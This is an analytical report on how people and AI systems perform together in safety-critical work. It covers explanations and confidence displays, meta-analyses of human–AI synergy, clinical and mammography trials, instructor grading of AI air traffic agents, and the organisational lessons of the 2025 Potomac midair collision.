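Designers often add explanations hoping to help people notice when a recommendation is wrong. Zhang describes an experiment in which 200 online participants identified people's professions from short biographies. The AI gave its answer either alone or with an indication of which parts of the text had led to it. The explanations reduced over-reliance when the biography was easy to classify. They helped less as the task became harder, and in the hardest cases they may have increased over-reliance.

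A likely reason is that someone who already has an idea of the answer can see when an explanation doesn't fit. For someone who doesn't, the explanation only makes the AI's answer seem better supported. This is a problem for safety-critical work, because people most want help with the hard cases, where they may have no answer of their own.

Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, explanations did not make dermatologists more accurate than plain advice did. Independent judgements, with a second person to settle disagreements, were more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which people working without help did correctly only 51 per cent of the time, so a second person's judgement was little better than chance.

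Explanations are more useful when they make the advice easier to check, as when a tower controller can compare the reason for a new runway order with the radar. Pilots in the diversion study mostly wanted this kind of information. Seventeen asked what the tool's figures covered, for example whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve. Only three wanted to know why it had recommended a particular airport. A note saying "traffic not included" beside the recommendation for Hanover might have helped, although the pilots had heard this at the start and most of those who saw recommendations still overlooked the traffic.

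Some systems direct people to the evidence without suggesting an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool that shows pathologists the parts of an image that might contain a tumour, but not its estimate of how likely a tumour is. Its designers made it flag suspicious areas generously, so that a pathologist who finds nothing in them can be fairly sure the rest of the image is clear. The pathologist makes the diagnosis but still depends on the tool not to miss an area.

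### What a confidence figure adds

An AI system can also show how likely its answer is to be right. Zhang reports that this has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on a system, something most explanations have not done. However, the stated likelihood must be calibrated as described earlier, and models can be wrong while showing high confidence.

Suppose an air traffic controller is right in 80 per cent of cases. An AI system is right 99 per cent of the time in half of the cases and 70 per cent of the time in the other half, averaging 84.5 per cent. If the display shows which half a case belongs to, the controller can follow the system in the first half and decide alone in the second. Together they will be right in 89.5 per cent of cases. If the system shows 90 per cent confidence in the second half as well, the controller has good reason to follow it there too, and the gain over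 the system alone disappears.

Even an accurate figure may not help. If the system were right 98 and 82 per cent of the time in the two halves, it would be more accurate than the controller in both, and the figure would give the controller no reason to overrule it. The benefit in the first example also depends on the controller still being right 80 per cent of the time in cases that the system finds hard. It shrinks if the controller finds the same cases hard.

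In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who were shown the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than people who saw only an explanation. The researchers had simulated the AI's mistakes as failures to recognise an ingredient, and a confidence figure does not show what the AI has failed to recognise. The same is true of a diversion tool that leaves out traffic. It could show high confidence in a correct assessment of the runway and weather at Hanover, and the operator would still not know that traffic had been left out.

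### Matching the remedy to the time available

A 30-second wait matters little when someone is choosing an ingredient, but in that time two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each would together cover 7.5 nautical miles. The table suggests measures for different kinds of decisions. None of the experiments above tested decisions that people had to make within seconds, so the advice for the fastest ones is based on reasoning about the time available.

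| Time available | Example | Measures that fit | Measures that take too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Obeying a collision-avoidance command | A fixed priority rule; simulator practice | Judging first; explanations; a second opinion |
| A minute or two | Turning an aircraft out of a predicted conflict | Hints on the radar display; a short reason that the controller can check at a glance | Recording an estimate; waiting periods |
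| About ten minutes | Choosing a diversion airport | Hints during normal flight; crew names its choice before seeing a recommendation | Separate full analyses |
| Days or weeks | Setting a crosswind limit | Independent or human-first analysis; a second person to examine disagreements | None of these |

For fast decisions, most of the thinking has to happen beforehand. A pilot who has followed the hints for an hour can use a recommendation as a second opinion, even with only a minute to read it. This preparation can lose its value when the situation changes. After the engine failure, the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft kept moving, and then had to reassess the airports. A tool could help by showing what has changed since the crew last looked.

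For slow decisions, the difficulty is usually the schedule. The analyst assessing the hangar has time to write a list of hazards before opening the AI's version, and the airline can give the AI the airport data without the analyst's list. A colleague can then examine every hazard that appears on only one list. But if a manager shortens the analysis from two weeks to two days because the AI produces its list in minutes, the analyst will probably start from the AI's list. The airline should therefore set aside time for the analyst's own list before anyone sees how quickly the AI can produce one.

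## When operator and AI together do better than either alone

Giving analysts time to work independently, or pilots hints before a recommendation, takes money and effort. To find out whether it is worthwhile, an organisation has to compare how well the person and the AI perform together with how well each performs alone. Suppose a nurse working alone judges 80 per cent of patients correctly, an AI system judges 90 per cent correctly, and the nurse using the system judges 86 per cent correctly. This is augmentation, because the nurse does better with the AI than without it. Synergy would require the nurse and the AI together to exceed 90 per cent.

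Augmentation may be all an organisation needs. If the law or the job requires a person to decide, a tool that improves their decisions is useful even if the tool would do slightly better alone. Synergy matters when the organisation could let the AI decide alone. In the example, the nurse and AI together make four fewer correct judgements in every 100 than the AI alone, but a study that never tested the AI alone would show only the gain of six over the nurse alone.

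### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as language models. An effect size puts results from different tests on one scale. They used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people with AI average 75 points, people without it average 70 and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.5.

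People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average human–AI pair does better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In these, the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The 95 per cent confidence interval, −0.52 to −0.18, excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall.

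The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, when they pooled 370 effect sizes from studies of mostly older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). The two analyses share hardly any studies, which makes the pattern more credible.

The method probably exaggerates the shortfall slightly. Even when a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and the analysis compares their joint score with that higher score. This matters only when the two are close in ability, and it is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

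### Why the average says little about a particular system

Results varied widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 93 per cent of the variation reflects real differences in people, tasks and systems rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own system will come close to the average gain.

AI helped people most where it was better than they were, mainly in decision-making tasks. Pairs also did better, by both measures, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People recruited online to do small paid tasks benefited less than others.

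Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although in some experiments they failed to help people spot bad advice. These findings could both be true if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI. That would raise people's scores when the AI is usually right, but wouldn't help them catch its mistakes.

These patterns suggest possible causes but do not establish them. The researchers tested many features one at a time and did not correct for the number of tests, so some patterns may be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have used better AI or more suitable tasks.

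Few of the experiments resemble safety-critical work. The analysis excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, including many of the risk scores and conflict alerts that operators use today. The researchers started partly from earlier reviews of education, software development, creative work, office productivity and medicine, and only medicine is close to the decisions of a controller or nuclear operator. The analysis also puts speed, accuracy and creative quality on the same scale, so a gain in essay-writing speed can count as much as a gain in diagnostic accuracy.

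The evidence on synergy comes from only 54 experiments. Removing eight outliers shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A model from another company checked 30 papers at each stage and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but 30 papers are too few to rule out occasional mistakes.

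### What synergy requires

An average can't show why a particular pair falls short. To find out, Campagner and colleagues record for each case whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). They call the resulting three-digit code a reliance pattern. In a 101 case, the AI was wrong and the person kept their own right answer. In a 010 case, only the AI was right and the person rejected its advice.

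The pair gains on the AI in 101 cases and loses to it in 010 cases. If the final decision never changes when the person and the AI agree, the pair beats the AI only when

P(101) > P(010).

To do better than the AI alone, the pair needs the person to correct the AI's mistakes more often than they reject its correct advice. If the AI alone is better than the person alone, this condition is enough for synergy, because a pair that does better than the AI also does better than the person.

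Take 1,000 decisions in which the person would be right 800 times and the AI 900 times, with independent errors:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Person wrong** | 180 | 20 |

If the person rejects the AI's advice in 10 per cent of the 180 cases where only the AI is right, the pair loses 18 correct decisions. To do better than the AI alone, the person must then correct more than 18 (22.5 per cent) of the 80 AI errors they are able to correct. If they correct half, the pair makes 922 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the AI alone. Resolving every disagreement correctly would bring the total to 980.

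The requirement becomes much stricter as the AI improves. If the AI were right 990 times in 1,000, with the person's accuracy unchanged and errors still independent, only the person would be right in eight cases and only the AI in 198. Wrongly rejecting the AI's advice in 10 per cent of those 198 cases would lose about 20 correct decisions, more than the eight the person could gain by correcting the AI. For the two together to have any chance of beating the AI alone, the person would have to wrongly reject less than about 4 per cent of its advice in the 198 cases.

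The person can also add less when they and the AI make the same mistakes. If the AI that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right fails mostly on cases that people also find hard, the person might be right on only 20 of the 100 it gets wrong, instead of 80. Even perfect use of the person's judgement would then raise the total only to 920. An organisation choosing between two equally accurate systems should therefore check which one makes mistakes that its staff can recognise.

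### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their method to seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an answer from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table cover cases where the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers rejected |
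|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 of 223 | 238 of 284 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 of 83 | 102 of 173 |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 of 485 | 649 of 1,025 |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 of 397 | 350 of 534 |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 of 50 | 9 of 47 |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 of 635 | 345 of 519 |
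| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 of 1,494 | 251 of 1,078 |

Clinicians improved with AI in all seven studies, but clinicians and AI together beat the AI alone in only the last three. In the other four, the AI alone was better than the clinicians alone. The researchers call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes.

In those four studies, however, clinicians corrected at least 84 per cent of the AI errors they had a chance to correct. They fell short because they also rejected most of the AI's correct answers when these contradicted their own. With the knee scans, they kept their first answer in 440 of 507 disagreements. They would have been more accurate if they had deferred to the AI every time. Like the veterinary radiologists who judged first, these clinicians were too reluctant to change their minds.

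A stronger AI makes synergy harder, mainly because the operator has fewer errors to correct and more chances to reject good advice. The margin can be narrow. In the small-bowel study, the pair made only 21 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone, out of 4,480.

The large gain for spinal fractures is based on only 288 decisions. Some final answers also changed even though the clinician and the AI had agreed. Of the 14 cases where both were wrong, 10 ended with the right answer, and of the 177 where both were right, 16 ended with a wrong one. The clinicians had evidently reconsidered for reasons other than disagreement with the AI. Part of the improvement may therefore come from looking at the image twice, which a hospital could arrange without buying an AI system.

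### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish breast-screening trial used AI mainly to decide how much human attention each scan should get, whereas in laboratory studies a person usually accepts or rejects an AI's answer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan.

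In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists detect possible cancers. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of scans went to a single reader. That is roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of 45 per cent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) gives the measured reduction as 44.2 per cent. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, or about one more cancer for every 700 women screened. Gommers and colleagues found no increase in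 false alarms, and 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups.

Finding more cancers is useful only if it helps patients. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20 per cent or more. The result meets that standard, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

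Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Many of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or such overdiagnosis. Reported sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, but this doesn't show whether finding the extra cancers helped patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers also raises it.

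The trial is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it, with much less work. It can't show synergy, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much came from help with detection.

Other evidence suggests that the radiologists contributed to the results. In a retrospective study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7 of the software, which was used in Sweden, gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found at screening. About one in eight scored lower, and in the Swedish trial a radiologist would still have looked at those scans. The software gave its top score to roughly 100 women in every 1,000, but in the trial's interim results radiologists called back only about 22 per 1,000,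 sparing many women with high scores unnecessary tests.

Researchers can compare every arrangement fairly, including AI alone, by having people and AI judge the same scans separately. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results. In its 58,344 screenings, one radiologist plus AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists detected 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

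### Testing people on the AI's worst cases

Few organisations can run a trial with 100,000 participants before they introduce a system. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed a smaller test, which they call Joint Activity Testing. Testers choose cases from easy to hard, including some where the AI is badly wrong. They measure how people perform on the same cases with and without the AI, and report the results separately for cases where the AI performs well, moderately well and badly.

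Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes marking the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. Good performance meant rating concern high for patients who went on to have an emergency and low for the others.

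*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well participants told emergencies apart from other patients, so a loss can exceed 100 per cent. If, without AI, participants rated emergencies four points higher than other patients, a 100 per cent loss would remove the gap and a 120 per cent loss would reverse it, leaving emergencies rated 0.8 points lower.

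Nurses working alone easily assessed some of the patients whom the AI misjudged, so the two could have complemented each other. But nurses who saw a misleading prediction lost their advantage on those patients. Adding notes about the relevant data made little difference, even when the data contradicted the prediction.

An average can hide this. Suppose an AI gives its best kind of prediction for 90 per cent of patients, which improves performance by 60 per cent, and its worst kind for the rest, which reduces performance by 108 per cent. The average gain is 43 per cent. A hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the system without learning that its nurses would be less worried about some emergencies than about stable patients.

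Most participants in the test were students, and they rated their concern instead of treating patients. Because the testers pick the difficult cases, the results show what happens when the AI fails but not how often it will fail. To estimate the overall benefit, a hospital has to combine these results with the AI's error rate on its own patients. The test also has to be varied enough to include the kinds of failure the hospital fears most. Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) gives the researchers' two minimum requirements for deployment, which are to test people and AI together and to cover both strong and weak AI performance. Both are reasonable, and a test with a few dozen participants would be cheap compared with a bad purchase.

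### Grading an AI like a trainee controller

Before testing an AI with people, it helps to know what the AI can do alone. This is difficult in air traffic control, because good controlling involves much more than keeping aircraft apart. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents against the standards that people have to meet. Their project, Bluebird, brings together the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute.

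New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course, with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector. The researchers rebuilt these exercises in their own simulator. AI agents can practise on the training exercises, but their developers do not see the exam exercises beforehand. Instructors watch an agent control traffic for three half-hour sessions and grade it on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor reads their reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. The test leaves out radio communication and the course's human factors grade, which covers qualities such as resilience after a mistake.

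To check whether the grades were consistent, at least seven instructors independently assessed each of 19 recorded sessions, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's W, another measure of agreement, was 0.64 out of 1. This agreement is better described as moderate, although Carvell and colleagues call it strong. It is far above chance, and instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. A single instructor's grade is still too uncertain to decide whether an agent is safe, so the method needs the separate assessor.

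The researchers tested two agents in January 2025. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet safety constraints. Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. The developers revised Hawk using the instructors' comments, for example by making it look for conflicts earlier. In August 2025 the revised Hawk was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination, but still unsatisfactory in safety.

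Hawk kept every pair of aircraft far enough apart in the August exercises, so it would have scored full marks on a test that only counted aircraft coming too close. But the instructors found one unsafe instruction and six occasions when it failed to *ensure* separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes, a pilot responds slowly or the controller gives no further instruction. Hawk's aircraft stayed apart partly because none of these things happened.

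Hawk's improvement may be partly specific to the test, since the agents seem to have faced the same three exam exercises both times. New exercises would show whether it had learned to control traffic better in general. The basic course is also much simpler than real operations, and neither agent represents the most capable AI of late 2026. The method will still be useful for other agents, because instructors can grade any system that can control the simulator.

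The instructors graded the agents' work but did not control traffic with them, so the grades can't measure how well a person and an agent would work together. The grades do indicate where a supervisor would have to be most alert. A natural next study would put qualified controllers in charge of an agent like Hawk and include exercises in which it leaves aircraft without guaranteed separation. If controllers intervened only after two aircraft were already getting close, their supervision would add little to the existing alarms.

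### Who should have the final say

Organisations often promise that a person will make the final decision. If the AI becomes more accurate than the person, keeping that promise may start to cause harm. When the AI is right 99 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, the person has to be very selective about overruling it, because each wrong rejection could mean a missed cancer or an unnecessary diversion.

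People working with an AI can be much less accurate than the AI alone. In a trial that Sánchez describes, fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial had only six cases, and the doctors may have asked the model poor questions as well as rejecting good answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the gap may be wider with newer ones.

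The best argument for keeping a person in charge is that accuracy weights every mistake equally, even when some cause far more harm than others. Suppose that in 10,000 decisions a person makes 200 mistakes, each causing one unit of harm. An AI makes 100 mistakes, of which 98 cause one unit each and two are disasters that cause 100 units each. The person causes 200 units of harm in total, and the AI causes 298.

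If the person can overrule the AI and prevents both disasters, but wrongly rejects 50 good answers at one unit each, the total falls to 98 + 50, or 148. The pair makes 148 mistakes, more than the AI alone, but does less harm than either the AI or the person alone. If the person prevents only one disaster, the total is 248, and the organisation would have done better without the AI. The case for letting people overrule the AI therefore depends on whether they can catch the rare, severe failures.

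People who see the AI's answer first may miss errors they would have caught alone. Sánchez cites a study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the nurses in Ohio had the same difficulty. Operators' authority is more valuable when they have information of their own, as in Meehl's broken-leg case, or judge the case before seeing the AI's output.

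People may also be better at noticing that conditions have changed. An AI trained on ordinary traffic could give a confident answer during an unprecedented airspace closure, while a controller would at least know the situation was unusual. However, many changes are too gradual for anyone to notice one case at a time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's mammography system detected 54.1 per cent of cancers in past scans, against 43.7 per cent for the first human reader, with slightly more false alarms. When the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold.

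A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, failed more seriously. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had the final say, but each saw only a few patients at a time and couldn't tell how poorly the model performed overall. Even when doctors decide about individual patients, an organisation needs someone to monitor performance across all cases, and it needs the authority to switch the system off.

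Another reason to keep a person in charge is that patients and passengers want someone to answer for a decision, and a model can't be disciplined or sued. But a clinician may be blamed for following bad advice and also for rejecting good advice. Sánchez cites a 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. An organisation can take responsibility for the whole system, including the choice to let it act alone, instead of relying on a clinician's signature.

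AI can already do some narrow tasks without a specialist checking its results at the time. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system working this way screened for eye disease. It detected 87.2 per cent of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it, meeting targets the American regulator had approved in advance. The task has a clear outcome, and a follow-up examination can correct a false positive, whereas an air traffic controller has much less room to correct a wrong instruction to an aircraft.

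When an AI is clearly better at a well-defined task, conditions are stable and its mistakes are recoverable, a rule that people always have the final say is hard to defend. Where a rare failure could be catastrophic, people should keep the power to intervene, but they need a realistic way to recognise that failure. A vague doubt is a poor reason to overrule an accurate system, so organisations should ask for a specific reason that someone can check later, except in emergencies, when there may be no time to give one.

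An organisation can count how often its staff were right to overrule the AI. For common decisions, a few months of records may be enough to show whether overruling it helps. Severe failures are too rare for records to show this, so the organisation will have to stage some in a simulator to learn whether staff would catch them.

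## How organisations turn risk evidence into action, or fail to

A risk estimate prevents accidents only if someone with enough authority acts on it. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that, before the collision, several databases held years of evidence of helicopters and airliners passing close to each other near the airport.

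### The collision over the Potomac

The jet was approaching from the south when the tower asked its crew to land on runway 33, a little-used secondary runway. The approach to that runway passes over Route 4, a charted helicopter route along the river's east bank. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter over the bank at the route's 200-foot altitude limit would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path.

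In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the investigators' full analysis. One controller was handling both the airliners and the helicopters, up to 12 aircraft at once. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. The crew replied that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by eye. The controller agreed. Investigators think the crew probably never saw the jet, according to Associated Press' *FAA mandates radar separation for helicopters and planes* (2026).

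A conflict alert then sounded in the tower. Such alerts were common there, and investigators heard one in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit button at that moment and the crew missed the instruction. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

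### What the databases contained

The table shows what some of the main sources recorded near the airport. In the "pooled programme", the FAA and more than 250 aviation organisations share safety data.

| Source | Period | Encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-based risk system | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically; 85 of these within 1,500 feet and 200 feet | FAA, pooled programme |
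| Flight-path system | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet; 348 within 500 feet | FAA |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 close calls | Airlines, pooled programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 close calls | FAA, pooled programme |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | None | Army |

The radar-based system recorded about 390 encounters a month. The flight-path system, which the NTSB used to count only helicopters on two river routes, recorded 65.6 a month within 1,000 feet. That average implies about 62 months of data, but the stated period is 86 months, so some months are presumably missing. The flight-path data also showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights through the part of Route 4 where the collision happened exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

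Before the accident, these numbers were a less obvious warning than they seem now, because all 85 of the closest encounters had ended safely. If each had carried a collision risk above about 3.5 per cent, the chance of 85 safe outcomes in a row would have been less than 5 per cent. But there were about 26 such encounters a year, so the record was consistent with anything from nearly one collision a year to one every few centuries. Managers could not tell from the count alone which was closer to the truth.

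They had a simpler reason to act. The map showed a 75-foot gap, and the altitude data showed that helicopters often flew high enough to eliminate it. An engineer could have recognised the danger without estimating how often a collision would happen.

One measure even made the airport look safer than average. Airliners there received 13.9 collision-avoidance commands per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, which ranked the airport 114th out of 257. But the equipment doesn't issue these commands to aircraft descending below 900 feet, because too many would be false, so it issued none where Route 4 ran under the approach. A more sophisticated model trained on those commands would have underestimated the risk in the same way.

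### Where the evidence stopped

The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. It defined a near midair collision as an event in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and a collision is possible, or in which a crew reports a collision hazard. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether a collision was possible. Price (2026) explains in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the NTSB received conflicting estimates of the number of encounters and had to set up a group to reconcile them.

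Without an agreed measure, nobody could say whether 390 encounters a month was high for a busy airport, or whether the number was rising. The FAA already had a model that ranked the encounters by risk. A better model could have ranked them more accurately, but someone would still have had to decide how many encounters, of what kind, should trigger a review of the route.

The evidence was also split between organisations. The Army didn't take part in the pooled programme or monitor its helicopters' flight data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, saw pooled data three to six months late and had no access to the radar-based counts. Helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off an alert in an airliner's cockpit, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

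Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to identify the other aircraft in 366 collision-avoidance commands near the airport. They confidently identified 123, of which 56 were helicopters, nearly all belonging to police or medical operators. Better matching software could have identified more operators to notify, but the FAA had no process for notifying them.

A third obstacle was the way the FAA reviewed events. Its risk system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions. They looked at encounters one at a time and mostly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without breaking a rule. In 2022 the FAA started a process that looked for patterns across events, but stopped it after three months for revision. When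 the NTSB finished its report, the FAA still had no date for introducing the process nationwide.

At 15 minutes each, one analyst could have reviewed all 390 encounters a month in about 98 hours, which is less than a full-time job. The 85 closest, spread over several years, would have taken about half an hour a month. A shortage of reading time therefore doesn't explain the failure. After the accident the FAA mapped where the encounters clustered, and it could have made that map years earlier without AI.

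AI might have helped most with the written reports. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports over 11 years, and only about one in 1,900 described a close call between a helicopter and an aeroplane. When the NTSB asked for evidence, the FAA used a text-sorting model to group the relevant reports by theme, including missed traffic warnings and evasive manoeuvres near runway 33. If someone had thought to ask about helicopters, running the same search every month before the accident could have brought these scattered reports together.

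Tower controllers had already warned managers of the danger, so a better model would have given managers no new information. In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A group of controllers then proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members couldn't recall hearing why managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charts used that term for places on the ground. The FAA was also supposed to review the route every year, but could not give the NTSB any record of having done so.

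Some employees withheld information out of fear. Several FAA employees spoke to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. One described events that should have been reported but weren't, and harassment for objecting to unsafe practices. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports Homendy's testimony that retaliation occurred even after the organisations at the NTSB's hearing had promised there would be none.

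However, the tower's controllers said they felt comfortable using the confidential reporting system, which received about 40 reports a year about the airport. In the Army units, investigators found little fear of punishment but hardly any reporting. Pilots left the paperwork to their safety officers. Radar monitoring would have picked up events that nobody reported, whatever the reason, but it couldn't have made managers more willing to hear about them.

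### What the FAA has changed

The FAA immediately restricted helicopter flights near the airport and removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. It also cut hourly arrivals from 36 to 26, then raised them to 30 in January 2026, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

In March 2026 the FAA stopped controllers from relying on visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes at more than 150 busy airports. Controllers must now use radar to keep the aircraft a set distance apart. NPR's *FAA tightens safety rules for helicopters and planes around major airports* (2026) reports that the FAA based the change on its own data analysis and two recent close calls in Texas and California. The change directly addresses a main cause of the accident, but it came nearly 14 months later.

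In February 2025 the FAA also used AI tools on this kind of data to look for airspace similar to Washington's, according to CBS News' *FAA implements changes to LA-area airport to lower risk of midair collisions*. One place it found was Van Nuys Airport, near Los Angeles, where aircraft circling to land could conflict with airliners arriving at neighbouring Burbank. The FAA lowered the Van Nuys circuit by 200 feet. Early data showed fewer collision-avoidance alerts for Burbank arrivals, so the FAA made the change permanent.

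This is a good example of analysis leading to action and then to a check on the result. It is weaker evidence that AI can find a hazard before the first accident, because the collision had given the FAA an example to match. People had also noticed the problem at Burbank. Homendy said airlines had called to warn that the next midair collision would happen there and that nobody at the FAA was listening.

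The wider reforms are slower. In December 2025 the FAA announced a single safety management system (SMS) for the whole agency, to replace the separate ones in its branches. In July, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was no closer to fixing many of the serious gaps. That is harsh, given that the FAA had redrawn the routes and restricted visual separation, but dangerous encounters have continued, including one in August described in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026).

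In November a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that some of the risks around Reagan National Airport (DCA) remained. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the committee found the FAA had not consistently used safety data to spot new hazards or to check whether its corrective actions worked. The committee wants Congress to require a public safety and capacity review before it allows more flights.

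Equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft has taken longer still. The NTSB told the FAA in 2008 that requiring it would improve safety, especially near airports. In the NTSB's simulation of the accident, such equipment warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the actual warning. As late as November 2024, the FAA said its existing requirements were adequate. Congressional leaders reached an agreement in principle on the issue in November 2026, but it wasn't clear whether the Pentagon supported it, according to *Families of victims of D.C.-area midair collision push for more safety measures* (Rose, 2026).

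### Schedules, money and who carries the risk

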